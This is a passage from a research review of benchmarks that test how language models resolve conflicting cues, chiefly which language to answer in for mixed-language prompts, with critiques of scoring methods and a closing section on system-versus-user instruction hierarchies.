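Testers have to multiply the component scores for each response before averaging. Across the 20 models in MTM-Bench, the three components average 0.893, 0.905 and 0.880, and the product of those averages is 0.711. Average joint success is higher, at 0.745, which means that failures on different components tend to occur in the same responses. Joint success is a good estimate of how often a user gets a fully usable answer, but it does not show what went wrong. GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite have nearly the same joint success, 0.781 and 0.767, but the first was better at meaning and the second at format. Joint success also falls as a tester adds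 requirements, so values from benchmarks with different numbers of components are not comparable.

### Faults in the original image test

Geirhos and colleagues used the preference ratio to score responses to their images, such as the one with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin. Kim and colleagues object to this ratio, the list of permitted answers and the images.

A network that recognises the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same ratio, 0.8, as one that manages 80% and 20%, although the second is ten times better at using either cue. A rise in shape preference may therefore only mean that the network has become worse at using texture. This appears to happen with adversarial training, which exposes a network to images with tiny disruptive changes. Networks trained this way show a significant rise in shape preference on the original images, but when Kim and colleagues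 measured the two cues separately, the method did not improve the use of either one. In one heavily trained network, the shape score fell from 0.56 to 0.43 and the texture score from 0.57 to 0.50.

The objection to the permitted answers is that networks normally choose among ImageNet's 1,000 categories, while the test considers only a preselected few. Suppose a network ranks "rabbit" first, "cat" second and "dog" third for an image. If "rabbit" is not on the short list, the test records "cat" and credits the network with recognising a cue that it did not recognise. Restricting the labels raised the average accuracy of convolutional networks from 4% to 20% for shape and from 21% to 30% for texture.

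This inflates claims about what the networks can recognise, but it distorts the preference ratio less. Kim and colleagues report the ratio with and without the restriction for 14 convolutional networks with standard training, and the two values differ by less than 7 points in every case. For ResNet-50, the restriction raised the share of shape answers from 19% to 22%.

The most serious objection is that style transfer gives the tester no control over how much of each cue survives in an image. In one image, a keyboard's outline almost disappears under elephant skin, and some of the textures show traces of the object they came from. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture category of such images. They were right 78% of the time about shape and 42% of the time about texture. They also often disagreed with one another about texture, with an agreement score of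 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

These figures cast doubt on the human results in the original comparison. Some people may have chosen shape because they could not make out the texture, rather than because they preferred shape by default.

### A replacement that shows one cue at a time

The replacement dataset, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images in 20 categories. Ten categories have a distinctive shape, such as an hourglass, and ten have a distinctive texture, such as a strawberry. Each image shows only one cue. Kim and colleagues show shape by drawing the object's contours as white lines on black. They show texture by cutting patches from inside the object and rearranging them so that no outline remains. People named the shapes correctly 99% of the time and the textures 87% of the time.

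The new score uses the network's ranking of all its labels. For each image, it takes 1 divided by the rank *r* of the correct label, and then averages over the *N* images that show that cue:

Sensitivity = (1/*N*) × Σ (1/*r*)

A network scores 1 for an image if it ranks the correct label first, 0.5 if it ranks it second and 0.01 if it ranks it hundredth. These scores are averaged across images, so ranks of first, second and fourth would give (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) ÷ 3 = 0.58. Ordinary accuracy counts second place and hundredth place as equally wrong. Each network gets one average for shape and one for texture, and its preference for a cue is that cue's score divided by the sum of both scores. A standard ResNet-50 scores 0.563 for shape and 0.568 for texture, so it looks almost balanced, whereas the original test shows a strong preference for texture.

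To validate the measure, Kim and colleagues compared training methods that should change shape preference in a known direction. Four families of methods should increase it, and the new test detected a significant increase in all four. The original images showed a significant increase for only one and a significant decrease for another. However, none of the four increases was significant when the new test used less distinctive categories.

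A larger limitation is that REFINED-BIAS never puts cues in conflict. Kim and colleagues argue that preferences calculated from pure cues are better grounded, because a failure to recognise one cue can no longer be mistaken for a preference for the other. That is true, but two networks could recognise both cues equally well in isolation and still make opposite choices when the cues conflict. Because the test measures how well a model handles each cue alone, it would be a good control to run beside conflict items but can't replace them.

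### Whether the faults carry over to text

The criticism of the ratio applies equally to text, since the arithmetic is the same. How much it matters depends on how many responses follow neither cue, which varies between models. In the conflicts that Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested, Llama-3.1-8B fully or partly refused in 6.9% of its responses, compared with 0.1% for Qwen2.5-7B. A tester can avoid the problem by publishing how many responses follow each cue and how many follow neither, in both directions of the swap.

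The criticism of restricted labels applies to some text benchmarks, such as the two-option questions of Zhang and colleagues. It would also apply if a tester compared only the probabilities that a model assigns to "Thursday" and "Friday" when its most likely reply was that Ana and Ben disagree. It does not apply to open-ended responses, because the model can write anything. The rank-based score is harder to transfer to open-ended text, which has no equivalent of the fixed list of labels that an image network ranks for every picture.

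Checking whether a model can recognise both cues is easier in text than in images, and most of the benchmarks described so far include control conditions that test this. But those controls do not show that the two cues are equally strong. A model can follow a short system message perfectly in isolation and fail to follow it beside a long email. Neither text nor style transfer has an agreed measure of cue strength, so the best a tester can do with text is vary length and emphasis and see whether the preference holds.

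### How certain a score is

MTM-Bench collects 2,430 responses from each model, but they come from only 90 base items. A confusing sentence in one item may distort the responses to all 27 of its variants. The responses are therefore not independent, and treating them as independent makes the score look more certain than it is.

With *m* variants per item and a correlation of *ρ* between the results of two variants of the same item, the standard formula multiplies the variance of an average by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. If *ρ* is 0.2 and there are 27 variants, the factor is 6.2, and the 2,430 responses carry about as much information as 392 independent ones. The 95% margin of error around a success rate of 74.5% would then be 4.3 points instead of 1.7.

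Zhan and colleagues deal with this by bootstrapping, a method that estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. They draw base items at random with replacement, so an item can appear more than once or not at all. Each drawn item keeps all its variants and all the models' responses. They recalculate the score for each new sample and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The difference in joint success between the best and worst language was 11.3 points (interval 8.3 to 15.6) for the response language and 2.9 points (1.2 to 4.9) for the content language. Zhang and colleagues do the same with whole scenarios, each of which produces 48 requests.

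Resampling by base item can narrow the interval instead of widening it when a score compares two variants of the same item, because the item's own difficulty partly cancels out. In the invented set, the 20-point swap effect has an interval of roughly 1 to 39 points if the tester treats the 100 responses as independent, and about 4 to 36 if the tester resamples the two versions of each email together.

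An interval of this kind accounts only for the choice of items. In MTM-Bench, models did 1.1 points better when all three languages differed than when only the response language did, with an interval from 0.1 to 2.2. The interval excludes zero, but 12 of the 20 models showed the pattern and 7 showed the reverse, so it may not hold for other models. The right unit to resample also depends on the claim. Balp-Straffon and colleagues sent each model 114,800 prompts, built from 41 conflicts and 50 tasks. A claim about how a model treats system messages in general rests on those 41 conflicts, so its interval should come from resampling whole conflicts.

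## Choosing a response language when none is stated

People who mix languages in a prompt seldom say which language they want the response in. Oh and colleagues found a stated language in 45 of 335 conversations, and many of those were requests for a translation, where naming a language is part of the task. In the other 290, the model had to infer the language. Two patterns recurred. Some users put phrases from one language inside a sentence of the other, and some wrote a request in one language about a text in the other. OLA has a group of items for each pattern.

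### The two groups of items

The first group, called the Simple setting, consists of single questions. One asks in English why people do warm-up sets before the main exercise, with the words for "warm-up set" and "exercise" in Korean. English is the *matrix language* of this sentence, the language that supplies the grammar when words from another language are inserted. The expected answer is in the matrix language.

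Oh and colleagues began with 299 questions, 199 in English and 100 in Korean. GPT-4o then produced mixed versions by replacing noun phrases with their equivalents in the other language, without changing the word order. Native speakers judged the results, leaving 279 prompts with Korean grammar and 258 with English grammar. Inserting nouns is common among people who know one of their languages much better than the other. Bilingual speakers also switch languages between clauses or sentences, which these prompts don't cover.

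The second group, the Complex setting, pairs a request with a separate text in the other language. In half of its 60 request templates, the user asks about the text, for example for a beginner's explanation, and the expected answer is in the instruction language. In the other half, the user wants an edit or an addition, such as more details or a draft reply, and the expected answer is in the content language. Each template is used with five texts, with the request placed both before and after each text. The 57 templates that passed the human check with a Korean request therefore give 570 prompts, and the 54 that passed with an English request give 540.

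Because the two sets require opposite choices, no crude rule does well in the Complex setting. A model that always used the instruction language, always used the content language, or always answered in Korean would be right about half the time.

### Pass rates and the lean away from English

Oh and colleagues tested five models available at the end of 2025: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and the open-weight models Qwen 2.5, EXAONE 4 and OLMo 3.1, each with 32 billion parameters. Their pass rates were nearly perfect when the prompt named a language, but otherwise ranged from 60.9% to 85.8% in the Simple setting and from 57.9% to 68.0% in the Complex setting. The Complex scores are only about 8 to 18 points higher than a model would get by always answering in Korean, so these models had learned little of the distinction between questions and edits.

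The Simple scores average two halves with very different results. Gemini 3 Pro's 60.9%, the lowest of the five, is the average of 100% on prompts with Korean grammar and 21.7% on prompts with English grammar. It mostly answered in Korean, whichever language supplied the grammar.

Oh and colleagues built similar prompts with Chinese and Indonesian to see whether Korean was a special case. The table shows how often each model answered in English when the sentence had English grammar and some foreign phrases.

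| Model | Korean phrases | Chinese phrases | Indonesian phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.7% | 36.5% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.4% | 8.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 75.2% | 79.4% | 44.4% |
| EXAONE 4 | 52.3% | 67.7% | 68.0% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 57.4% | 32.5% | 31.5% |

GPT-5.1 answered in English only 8.8% of the time when an English sentence contained Chinese phrases, but it answered in Chinese 99.3% of the time when a Chinese sentence contained English phrases. Every model matched the language of the sentence's grammar more often when that language was Chinese. EXAONE 4 had the smallest gap, at 74.3% for Chinese sentences and 67.7% for English ones.

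Indonesian uses the Latin alphabet, so an unfamiliar script can't be what draws the models away from English on the Indonesian prompts. The researchers checked these extra prompts less thoroughly than the Korean ones. They confirmed the grammar themselves but did not ask a panel of speakers which language they would expect a reply in.

Capability doesn't explain the ranking either, since the two proprietary models came last on the Korean–English prompts. Oh and colleagues suggest that mixed-language examples in training may mostly have non-English answers. They also tried extra training, detailed prompts and step-by-step reasoning as remedies, with mixed results.

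The same tendency appears in the Complex setting, where pass rates were lower when the expected answer was in English. OLMo 3.1 passed 77.8% of the prompts that paired a Korean request with an English text, but 47.9% of those that paired an English request with a Korean text.

### What predicts the choice

Prompts with Korean grammar got Korean answers more than 99% of the time, so only the prompts with English grammar can show what influences a model's choice of language. Among these, prompts with a larger share of Latin letters were answered in English more often, and prompts with a larger share of Korean letters were answered in Korean more often.

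The language of the last word also predicted the language of the answer in every model, even when that word belonged to a short inserted phrase, but the language of the first word did not. The question about warm-up sets ends with the Korean word for "exercise", so this pattern suggests it is more likely to get a Korean answer than a version that ends in English, even if the two versions have the same grammar.

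These are correlations across different questions. A prompt that ends in Korean will often contain more Korean overall, so the two cues overlap, and the topic may vary with both. A stricter test would use two versions of each question, with the same words in a different order, so that only the position of the Korean phrase changes.

Position seems to matter less when the request and the text are separate. In the Complex setting, when the expected answer was Korean, most prompts passed whether the request came first or last. Many more prompts failed in both orders when the expected answer was English, so the order of the parts can't account for the lean away from English.

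### How the answers go wrong

When prompts used English grammar, most failures began at the first word, with the model opening in Korean and almost never returning to English. A few answers started in English and switched to Korean later. For example, GPT-5.1 was given an English question about advances in artificial intelligence, with the words for AI, medicine and finance in Korean. It opened with an English sentence and then wrote the body of its answer in Korean.

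With Korean grammar, the main language was nearly always right, and the faults were smaller, such as stray passages in a third language or words that changed script partway through. Words of the second kind appeared in about 2.5% of responses. In an answer about national liberation days, OLMo 3.1 wrote the word for "colonialism" in a mixture of Cyrillic and Korean letters. The pieces were recognisable by sound, but few Korean readers could have understood them. Oh and colleagues did not count Chinese characters, because Korean sometimes uses them legitimately, so the true rates may be higher. Qwen 2.5, for instance, ended one Korean answer about verb tenses with a garbled run of Chinese.

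Some answers passed the language test but still read badly. The models wrote English words in Korean letters where Korean has its own word, as with "mindfulness", or translated word for word where Koreans would use the English loanword. They also repeated terms in both languages. An answer can therefore pass OLA by being mainly in the expected language, even if a Korean reader would find it unnatural.

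### When the user changes language in mid-conversation

Every OLA prompt is a single message. In a longer exchange, the latest message may be entirely in one language while everything before it is in another. In *Query-Following vs Context-Anchoring*, Kim, Li Chen and Sotnikova (2026) tested this with 182 English conversations from MultiChallenge, a benchmark of multi-turn dialogues, which they translated into German, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic. To answer the final question, the model has to use something from earlier in the conversation. In 113 conversations this is information about the user, and in the other 69 it is an instruction from the first turn, such as a limit of four words per item.

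Each conversation has two versions in a single language and two in which the language changes at the final question. The earlier turns, including the assistant's, are written in advance, so the model produces only the last answer. The table gives the share of answers in the language of the final question, averaged over the four languages.

| Model | From English to another language | From another language to English |
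|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.6% | 95.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.3% | 73.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.1% | 7.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.3% | 51.9% |
| Command R+ | 89.3% | 0.8% |

When a user switched from English to another language, all five models usually switched too. When the user came back to English, GPT-5 still followed, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Command R+ hardly ever did. The answers were about as good as before. Claude Opus 4.5 met the task's criterion in 49.9% of conversations that returned to English and 48.5% of those that stayed in the other language throughout, so it had understood the English question.

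Kim and colleagues call GPT-5 "query-following" and the two models at the other extreme "context-anchoring". The second label fits only half of the results. When a conversation began in English, a context-anchoring model would have stayed in English, but Claude Opus 4.5 did so at most 4% of the time. Its behaviour is closer to answering in a non-English language whenever the conversation contains one, a tendency OLA also found.

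Tests without English suggest a more general ranking of languages. Claude Opus 4.5 answered in Arabic 81.3% of the time when the user switched from Spanish to Arabic, but in Spanish only 19.2% of the time when the user switched from Arabic to Spanish. The yes-or-no language check does not confirm that the remaining answers in the second test were in Arabic, but if they were, the model answered in Arabic about 81% of the time in both directions. On the same assumption, it chose German over Chinese about 64% of the time, whether German came first or last. GPT-5, by contrast, answered in the language of the final question at least 96% of the time in all four tests.

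Both studies tested Gemini 3 Pro, so their results can be roughly compared. After a conversation entirely in Chinese, the model answered an English question in English 72.5% of the time. When the English question itself contained a few Chinese phrases, it answered in English 36.5% of the time. The tasks differ, but Chinese phrases in the question seem to have affected the response language more than a whole conversation in Chinese before it.

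Longer conversations made some models less likely to return to English. Gemini 3 Pro returned to English in 82.4% of conversations with 3 to 5 turns and 60.9% of those with 11 or more. Smaller changes in other models were also statistically significant, but the tests treat the four translations of each conversation as independent cases, which overstates the evidence.

Kim and colleagues also added the system message "Always respond in the language of the user's most recent message", which makes an answer in the old language an error. Claude Opus 4.5 still returned to English in 7.1% of cases, compared with 7.7% without the rule, and GPT-5 and Command R+ also barely changed. OLA's control worked far better, perhaps because it named the language, whereas with this rule the model has to infer it.

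*Beyond Bilingual* (Bush, Minnaar and colleagues, 2026) examined how often people switch languages with a chatbot by observing 42 university students in Curaçao and Aruba. Many people there use Dutch, English, Spanish and the local creole, called Papiamentu in Curaçao and Papiamento in Aruba. Each student had two five-minute conversations with a chatbot, one about university life and one about local food and culture. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.5 or Llama 4 Maverick and always opened in English, but the students knew they could use any language.

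Between 28% and 67% of the students changed language between messages at least once, depending on the topic and the chatbot. Only 13 of their 479 messages mixed languages within a message. For users like these, the mid-conversation test is closer to everyday use than OLA's mixed sentences are. However, the sample is small, and the English opening probably encouraged English replies. Bush and colleagues conclude that a chatbot should not settle on a language after the first turn, because the user may still switch.

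### What counts as the wrong language

OLA's pass rates depend on its annotators' judgements. The six annotators, three native speakers of English and three of Korean, imagined having written each prompt and chose the language they would expect in reply. They were to answer "either" only when a prompt did not clearly favour one language. Oh and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least two annotators agreed, and they acknowledge that they did not analyse the disagreements.

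In both settings, people disagreed about twice as often when the grammar or the request was English. Of the 299 questions, the check removed 20 in the version with Korean grammar and 41 in the version with English grammar. In the Complex setting, it removed three of the 60 templates with a Korean request and six of those with an English request.

This is also where the models did worst, but the dropped prompts are too few to explain the low scores. If GPT-5.1 had received credit for all 41, its pass rate on English sentences with Korean phrases would have risen only from 24.4% to 34.8%. However, the check required agreement between only two annotators, so a prompt could stay in the benchmark even if someone else expected the other language. Rewording requests such as "write an essay" after the pilot had also removed one source of disagreement before the main check.

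A harder objection is that the right language may depend on who is asking. A Korean speaker with limited English might write a question in English, using Korean for the words they don't know. They may well welcome an answer in Korean, which OLA marks as wrong. OLA's annotators needed only a basic command of their second language, and a prompt alone gives a model little evidence of which language the user reads more easily.

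Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?*, built a benchmark called PULSE around this objection. PULSE combines mixed questions from OLA with new ones about cultural topics. Before each question comes a conversation in which an invented user reveals their background indirectly, for instance by asking for a simpler explanation or missing a joke. The user's first language is either Korean or English, and their command of the other is limited, working or native. The expected answer is in the user's first language, whatever the grammar of the question, unless they have a native command of both. In that case, it is in the matrix language, as in OLA.

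The open-weight models EXAONE 3.5 and Qwen 3.5 passed between 63.7% and 65.0% of these tests. A model that always answered in the matrix language, regardless of the user, would pass 66.7%, because it would be right for every user with a native command of both languages and for half of the rest. The two models did roughly this, and their answers showed almost no difference between users of limited, working and native proficiency.

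These results also qualify OLA's finding about the lean away from English. EXAONE 3.5 mostly answered English-grammar questions in English, even for users whose first language was Korean. It departed from the matrix language on about 19% of those users' English-grammar questions, compared with only 2% of Korean-grammar questions from users whose first language was English. The lean persists but is much smaller than in OLA, where EXAONE 4 answered in English about half the time. Because both the model and the presence of a preceding conversation differ from OLA, it is hard to say which change reduced the lean.

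Jang and colleagues tested a newer proprietary model, GPT-5.6 Terra, with a prompt that explained the language rule and asked it to work out the user's background. Of its answers, 63.2% passed, rising to 78.2% when the prompt also supplied the background. Inferring the background was therefore part of the difficulty, but the model often missed the expected language even when told the background. Because the prompt stated the rule, these failures were errors rather than defaults. The automatic classifier may have slightly overstated their number, because it counts unclassifiable answers as failures. Two experts checked 20 such answers and agreed that 16 were mainly Korean.

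PULSE's rule is also an assumption, and Jang and colleagues tested it with 25 native Korean speakers who also spoke English. For each combination of question and invented user, participants could choose up to two suitable answers from four. Two of the four fitted the rule, so random choices would fit it half the time.

| User's command of the second language | Choices that fitted the rule |
|---|---|
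| Limited | 81.4% |
| Working | 69.2% |
| Native | 61.4% |

Participants largely agreed that someone with a limited second language should get an answer in their first. For users with a native command of both languages, only 61.4% of choices fitted the rule OLA applies to mixed sentences, which is to answer in the matrix language. The participants were judging on behalf of imagined people, and none had English as a first language, so this does not overturn the stronger agreement among OLA's annotators. But it suggests that the matrix language is a weaker guide for fully bilingual users, and that an answer in the other language may be a mismatch for some of them and acceptable to others.

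Matching the language of the latest message also has limits. Kim and colleagues note that the best response depends on whether the user switched languages deliberately, which a model can't easily tell. People also don't always want to read the language they write in. Two-thirds of the students in Curaçao and Aruba said they mainly used English with AI systems, although most spoke Papiamentu, the local creole, with family and friends. Some may have chosen English because they expected the chatbot to handle it best. One student wrote in Papiamentu, received a reply in Spanish and then typed, in English, "Speak Papiamentu!" A model that matched the language of that last message would have answered in English.

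## Keeping to a stated language when the rest of the prompt is in another

When OLA's prompts named the response language, all five models almost always used it. Other benchmarks are harder, with more complicated tasks, more languages or stricter marking, and even strong models sometimes fail to keep to the stated language on them.

### The Language Confusion Benchmark

*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) presents the first systematic test of such lapses, which it calls "language confusion". Its Language Confusion Benchmark covers 15 languages in two settings. In the monolingual setting (2,600 prompts), the user writes in one language and expects an answer in the same language. In the cross-lingual setting (4,500 prompts), the user writes in English but asks for an answer in one of the other 14 languages, for instance by adding "Respond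 in French".

Only the cross-lingual prompts contain a conflict. The monolingual prompts serve as a control, since a model that answers Korean prompts in Korean can evidently write Korean.

The main score is the *line-level pass rate*, the share of responses in which every line is in the right language. The *word-level pass rate* covers smaller faults, such as an English word in an Arabic sentence, but it counts only responses that passed the line-level test. On its own it can mislead. If a model answers 99 of 100 Arabic prompts in English and one in flawless Arabic, its word-level pass rate is 100%. Marchisio and colleagues therefore also combine the line-level rate *L* and the word-level rate *W* in a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two:

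Combined pass rate = 2 × *L* × *W* ÷ (*L* + *W*)

For the model with one Arabic answer, this gives 2%.

The table shows line-level pass rates for some of the 12 models in the original study.

| Model | Monolingual | Cross-lingual |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 48.3% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 46.0% | 30.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.0% | 81.4% |
| Mistral Large | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| Command R | 98.6% | 68.1% |
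| Command R+ Refresh | 99.3% | 95.4% |
| GPT-4o | 98.9% | 92.4% |

Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 tended to switch to English. Llama 3 70B passed none of the Korean prompts and only 31.0% of the German ones, although nothing in those prompts called for English. Inability probably doesn't explain this, because the same model passed 98.8% of the Korean prompts before post-training. Command R, by contrast, nearly always matched the language of a monolingual prompt, but it failed about a third of the time when an English prompt asked for another language.

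More complicated requests caused more failures. GPT-4o passed more than 97% of the cross-lingual prompts in each of two sets of fairly simple requests, but 82.1% of those in a set that annotators wrote to be demanding. In one of these, the model must extract the statistical methods from a text, write five fill-in-the-blank questions and summarise the text in 100 words, and the prompt ends with "Reply in Turkish". The demanding prompts are also much longer, but Marchisio and colleagues found no clear relation between length and failure when they grouped prompts by length.

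Command R also did better when the language instruction was a separate sentence. It passed about 85% of those prompts, whether the instruction came at the start or the end, and 69% of prompts that included the instruction in the request itself, as in "Write an essay in Korean".

Later models do better on average. *Command A* (2025), a technical report from Cohere, reports cross-lingual scores of 93.0% for Qwen 2.5 72B, 91.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 91.3% for Llama 3.3 70B and 75.9% for Mistral Large 2. Cohere's own Command R+ Refresh scored highest, at 95.5%, but Cohere also built the benchmark, so its developers may have paid more attention to this fault than others did. GPT-4o scored 88.9% here, 3.5 points less than in the original study, so gaps of a few points between models mean little.

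Stray characters persist in somewhat newer models. In *Language Confusion Gate*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked translations that should have contained no Latin letters and found some in 0.35% of responses from Claude Sonnet 4, 0.67% from GPT-5-Chat and 5.07% from Qwen3-235B. Even a single character counts, so these faults are much smaller than answering in the wrong language.

The Language Confusion Benchmark caps each response at 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), so it misses any switch to the wrong language after that point. It also has no prompts that pair a request in one language with a text in another, so when a model answers a cross-lingual prompt in English, the cause could be the English request, the English text or a general tendency to answer in English.

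### One item in five versions

MTM-Bench can separate these explanations, because it fully crosses the three language roles. Its 90 base items fall into three families of 30:

- **Semantic reversal.** The wording of a text suggests one opinion, but the author holds another. One essay seems to praise a professor and turns out to be critical. The model answers yes or no and gives a brief reason.
- **Final-state extraction.** A notice mentions several times, places or contacts, and only the latest is still valid. The model has to give that value and nothing else.
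- **Language purity.** A short notice announces a change, and the model restates it entirely in the required language, apart from names and numbers.

One language-purity item uses an announcement that a workshop has moved from Room 401 to Room 327 and is still going ahead. The table shows five of the item's 27 variants. The one with an English instruction and a Chinese answer is the benchmark's own example, and the others follow the same scheme. The last column gives the average joint success (the share of responses with the right meaning, language and format) for all prompts with each row's pattern of languages, across all three families and all 20 models.

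| Instruction | Text | Correct answer | What differs | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Respond in English in one sentence." | English | "The workshop is now in Room 327 and is still on." | Nothing | 0.829 |
| "Responde en inglés en una sola frase." | English | The same English sentence | Instruction language | 0.795 |
| "Respond in English in one sentence." | Spanish | The same English sentence | Content language | 0.746 |
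| "Respond in Chinese in one sentence." | English | 研讨会改到327室举行,并未取消。 | Response language | 0.694 |
| "Responde en chino en una sola frase." | English | The same Chinese sentence | All three | 0.705 |

Each model received all 2,430 prompts without a system message or worked examples. Joint success averaged 0.745, ranging from 0.537 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.840 for Qwen3-Max. Even the best model failed at least one requirement in about one response in six, although a bilingual office worker would find the tasks easy.

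### Which role matters most

To compare the three roles, Zhan and colleagues averaged joint success for each language in each role.

| Role | English | Spanish | Chinese | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction language | 0.744 | 0.755 | 0.737 | 0.018 |
| Content language | 0.729 | 0.758 | 0.750 | 0.029 |
| Response language | 0.819 | 0.711 | 0.706 | 0.113 |

Changing the required response language shifted the average score about four times as much as changing the content language, and six times as much as changing the instruction language. English was the easiest language to answer in, but of the three content languages, it had the lowest scores.

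The effect of the response language depended on how much the model had to write. In final-state extraction, 12 of the 30 answers are identical in all three languages because they are values such as numbers or names. The range across response languages was only 0.052 in that family, compared with 0.163 in semantic reversal and 0.180 in language purity.

Some of the lost points came from errors in meaning rather than from using the wrong language. Responses in Chinese had the right meaning 85.1% of the time, compared with 94.2% for responses in English. In language purity, wrong or incomplete meaning was the main fault in Chinese answers, while Spanish answers also often kept English words such as "Room" or "Hall". The range of 0.113 therefore reflects both how well models write each language and how well they follow a request to use it.

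Comparing the matched prompts with those in which only the response language differs gives better evidence of whether models obey the language requirement. English, Spanish and Chinese are each the required language in a third of the prompts in each group, so the difficulty of any one language can't explain a gap between the groups. Responses met the requirement 97.5% of the time when the instruction, text and response languages all matched, but 86.0% when only the response language differed. Models that could write in the required language were thus more likely to fail to use it when the instruction and the text were in another.

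### Why counting mismatches fails

The number of languages in a prompt does not by itself determine how hard it is. The three kinds of prompt with two languages score from 0.694 to 0.795, depending on which role's language differs from the rest. Prompts with three languages score 0.705, slightly above those in which only the response language differs.

A better predictor is whether the required language appears elsewhere in the prompt, and where. The published averages can be regrouped to show this, weighting each class by its number of prompts:

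| Is the required response language also the language of… | Yes | No | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| the text? | 0.806 | 0.715 | 0.091 |
| the instruction? | 0.774 | 0.731 | 0.042 |

Scores are about 9 points higher when the text is in the required language, perhaps because the model can reuse its wording. The workshop notice in Chinese, for example, would already contain the Chinese for "workshop" and "Room 327". The required language appears in neither the text nor the instruction when only the response language differs or when all three languages differ, which would explain why these two classes have such similar scores.

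The regrouping also helps explain why the range for content language is only 0.029. A Spanish text helps with a Spanish answer and hinders an English or Chinese one, and averaging over all three answer languages largely cancels these effects. Content language matters a good deal, but mainly when it matches or conflicts with the answer language.

In *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Li, Xu and Xie (2025) found a larger effect when they changed only the language of the supporting text. They studied systems that look up documents and add them to the prompt before the model answers. The question, instructions and four worked examples were all in the target language, and the prompt told the model to answer in it. When the target was Chinese, replacing Chinese documents with English ones reduced the share of answers in Chinese from 92.0% to 68.4%.

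Most answers in the wrong language were in English, even when the documents were in Arabic or Russian, so the models were not simply copying the language of the documents. OLA showed the opposite tendency, away from English, but Li and colleagues tested two older and much smaller models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Many of the faults were also slight. Between about 55% and 74% of them, depending on the model and languages, were in how an answer wrote a name. MTM-Bench would not count many of these as faults, because it allows listed names to stay in their original form.

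### Do the failures fall on the same responses?

If failures on MTM-Bench's three requirements were unrelated, average joint success would be about 0.711, the product of the component averages. The observed average is higher, at 0.745, which suggests that failures tend to occur in the same responses.

This is only a rough check, because the averages pool very different models and prompts. A weak model fails each of the three requirements more often than a strong one, which alone would push the observed figure above the product. Repeating the calculation for each model removes this effect. Joint success still exceeds the product for all 20 models, but two MiniMax models account for about half of the total excess. For MiniMax-M2.5, the component scores multiply to 0.50, while joint success is 0.681. Its failures must overlap heavily, as they would if it sometimes returned nothing usable. For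 the other 18 models, the average excess is only 1.7 points.

Even one model's averages combine prompts of unequal difficulty. If a few base items are hard in every respect, failures will cluster on them even when one kind of failure doesn't cause another. Pooling the three families, however, makes failures look more scattered than they are within each family, because final-state extraction has the highest scores for meaning and language but the lowest for format. Counting the failures in each response would avoid these problems, and Zhan and colleagues released the scored responses needed to do this.

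### How far the results reach

MTM-Bench has 30 base items in each family, so it is better suited to comparing the three roles than to estimating how well a model would handle office work in general. The language-purity family consists of short administrative notices, so its results may not apply to longer or less formal writing.

Awkward wording in the machine-assisted Spanish items probably did little damage to the results, since Spanish had the highest average of the three languages both as the instruction language and as the content language. The scoring of Spanish answers is a greater concern, because no native or near-native speaker checked it and the rules are strict. For example, a Spanish answer fails if it contains "Professor Rivera", because the Spanish title is "profesor", with one "s".

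Relaxing the purity rule raised the scores of Spanish answers but barely changed those of Chinese answers. That check covered only prompts with both the instruction and the text in English, so it can't show how the looser rule would change the comparison between roles across the whole benchmark.

The choice of languages is the most important restriction. English, Spanish and Chinese are among the languages with the most training text, and models differ more in languages with little. Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on long-form writing in 141 languages. All five kept to the requested language almost perfectly in the best-resourced group of languages, but their results differed more in the two groups with the fewest resources.

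In shorter tasks covering 203 languages, such as telling a story or translating a text, the models could refuse but usually tried to answer, even when they did the task badly. In the least-resourced languages, a model may answer in the wrong language because it cannot write the right one. A conflict test in those languages would first need a control to check whether the model can write them.

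## System instructions against user instructions

Suppose a system message asks for a one-sentence summary of an email and the user asks for exactly three sentences. The model's developer usually has a rule for resolving such conflicts, even when the prompt does not include one. Under an *instruction hierarchy*, instructions from a more privileged source override those from a less privileged one. Businesses that build products on a model depend on this because otherwise any user could undo a product's settings. If the system message outranks the user, a three-sentence summary is an error, whereas a reply in an unexpected language is often only a default that users dislike.

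### The developers' rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives every instruction a level of authority. Root rules, which nobody can override, rank highest, followed by OpenAI's own messages, the instructions of the developer who built the product, and the user's instructions. Quoted text and tool outputs have no authority of their own. OpenAI uses the word "system" only for its own messages and calls the developer's standing instructions "developer" messages, but most researchers call these instructions system messages.

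The central rule is that "instructions with higher authority override those with lower authority." If two instructions have the same authority, the later one takes precedence. Dana's email should therefore get a one-sentence summary. The rule doesn't always go against the user, since many of OpenAI's own preferences are only guidelines. *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives the example of a user who asks the model to roast them, a request that should generally override OpenAI's policy against abuse.

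An Anthropic help page describes a similar order of priority for organisations that use Claude. If the organisation tells Claude to "Always respond in formal English" and an employee tells it to "use a casual tone", Claude responds formally.

That case is easy because the two instructions disagree only about tone. If an employee of the same organisation writes to Claude in French, the organisation still has precedence, but its instruction is ambiguous. The managers may want English from everyone, perhaps because colleagues will read the answers. Or they may have cared about formality and never thought about French speakers, in which case a formal answer in French would serve them better.

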